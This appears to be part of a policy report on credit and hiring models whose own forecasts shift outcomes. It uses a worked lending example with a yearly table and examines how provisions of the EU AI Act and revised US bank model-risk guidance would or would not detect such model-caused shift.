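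Monedo's unscored loans and the long practice of reject inference show that some lenders know about part of the problem. It is less clear whether lenders also ask if their interest rates cause defaults.

An organisation may also know about the problem and decide not to check for it. Workshop participants mentioned competitive pressure, the cost of monitoring and a lack of incentives to worry about harm to other people. A lender would have to charge some borrowers less than its model recommends to find out whether its pricing causes defaults, and it might not like the answer. Better training would mainly help lenders that had never thought to check.

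### One credit model, retrained once a year

The law could give such a lender a reason to check for model-caused shift. The earlier example of a lender that charges all its borrowers more interest when it forecasts more defaults can show whether it does. Without the extra interest, 20 percent of borrowers would default, and the extra interest adds a quarter of the forecast default rate to that figure. In this example, loans last one year and the model changes only when the lender retrains it each year.

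| Year | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 26.25% | 26.56% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 26.56% | 26.64% | 0.1 |

Anyone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model improves every year. The lender could discover that the forecasts are raising defaults by offering a randomly chosen group of borrowers loans without the extra charge and comparing default rates. A rule would therefore be useful here only if it applied to a frozen model and led the lender to make such a comparison.

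### When the European rules begin

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Cobalt lists recruitment and creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. So as of December 2026, no lender or employer has to meet them yet.

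The Act will apply to models already in use by the new date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The wording doesn't make clear whether retraining counts as a change of design. If a lender fits the same kind of model to the same features every year and only the weights change, it could argue that the design has stayed the same. If that argument succeeded, a private lender that launched its model in November 2027 might retrain it for many years without having to comply.

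### Systems that "continue to learn"

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act includes a rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after launch. Developers must do what they can to prevent "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

The frozen credit model probably falls outside this rule. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The model's weights stay fixed during the year, and if staff retrain it, the yearly change isn't automatic. A lender would have a weaker case for exemption if its software retrained and relaunched the model every January without anyone's approval.

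Freezing the model does not prevent the shift, however, since most of the rise in defaults comes in the first year, before any retraining.

The rule would also fit loan pricing badly even if the model learned continuously. By the fourth year its forecasts are almost exactly right, so they are hard to call biased. The higher interest changes whether borrowers repay, not the features the model receives as input. Repayment records do become training data, so a regulator could read "input" more broadly, but the lender would have grounds to object.

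Article 15 has more general requirements that do apply to frozen models. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, which researchers often treat as a robustness problem. If Article 15 covers such shift, a lender would have to make sure that a frozen model still worked after borrowers had responded to it, but could do so by retraining the model without finding out why the data had changed.

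### Bias in the data for the next model

Article 10 separately requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This duty applies whether or not the system continues to learn, so it should cover the data for each new version of a frozen model that is retrained yearly.

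A check for discrimination suits hiring better than the lending example. Li and colleagues estimated that an algorithm learning only from the applicants it selected would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half. An employer that compared the groups in its training data from year to year could notice such a fall. The lender in the example charges all its borrowers the same rate, so its defaults rise without any difference in treatment between groups, and a check for discrimination could easily miss the problem.

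An organisation needs data on ethnicity to check for ethnic bias. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, lets organisations process such data for this purpose if other data is not enough. They must delete the data once they correct the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An employer that wanted to track a gradual change over many years would therefore probably have to keep totals for each group instead of individual records.

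The lender may also have to repeat its conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and retraining might count as such a modification. Even then, an assessor who tested the new model on recent records would approve the change, because each retrained model looks like an improvement until it is launched.

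### Monitoring after sale

Article 72, on monitoring after a system goes on sale or into use, has no exception for frozen models. It applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed and then market it or use it under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Financial institutions may include this work in the monitoring they already do under financial services law.

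The rules that class credit and hiring models as high-risk were postponed in July 2026. Article 72 itself was not postponed, but in practice providers of these models don't have to do anything under it until December 2027.

The lender in the example could meet much of what Article 72 requires by filing its table of forecasts and defaults for every year the model was in use. By the fourth year, it could report a nearly perfect forecast. Article 72 does not require a provider to establish why performance changed, to keep a hold-out group or to record how staff acted on each prediction.

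Article 72 also requires a provider to analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. This might reveal some of the hidden loops that Sculley and colleagues described, such as those between lenders that use the same credit files. The article does not similarly require providers to analyse how borrowers respond.

When a lender buys its model, the vendor is the provider and has the duty to monitor it, but the lender sets the interest rates and holds the repayment records. Article 72 mentions data that users of the system may supply, but does not itself require them to supply any. A vendor that received only scores and repayments could not test whether the interest rates had caused defaults.

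The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. It could use the template to ask providers how decisions based on their system might have affected the outcomes they record, which would do more to expose model-caused shift than asking for another measure of accuracy.

### What American bank supervisors expect

American banks had worked since 2011 under SR 11-7, a document on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal supervisors replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also rescinded a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

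The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and machine learning, including the frozen credit model, but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The guidance is voluntary, so supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

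Under this guidance, monitoring means checking that a model performs as expected despite changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". The guidance does not mention changes caused by the model. The list could cover some of them, since an applicant who has learned to raise a score is a changed client, and a loan priced by predicted risk is arguably a changed product. But a bank can record that its clients have changed without checking whether its model was the cause.

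The guidance suggests that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop its model when outcomes persistently differ from forecasts. Following this advice could make matters worse. If the lender in the example recalibrated every year, it would push defaults up further and arrive at the stable model, and its files would show a prompt response to each deviation.

The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are losses, reporting errors and poor decisions at the bank. If the extra interest more than covers the extra defaults, the bank may suffer no such consequences, even though nearly seven more borrowers in every hundred default.

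A bank following the guidance would most likely discover the cause through what supervisors call "effective challenge". This is critical review of a model by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Such an expert could suggest lending to a few hundred randomly chosen borrowers without the extra charge. If about 20 percent of them defaulted, compared with more than 26 percent of the others, the bank would have good evidence that its own forecasts were raising defaults. The guidance does not suggest this test, so the expert would have to think of it.
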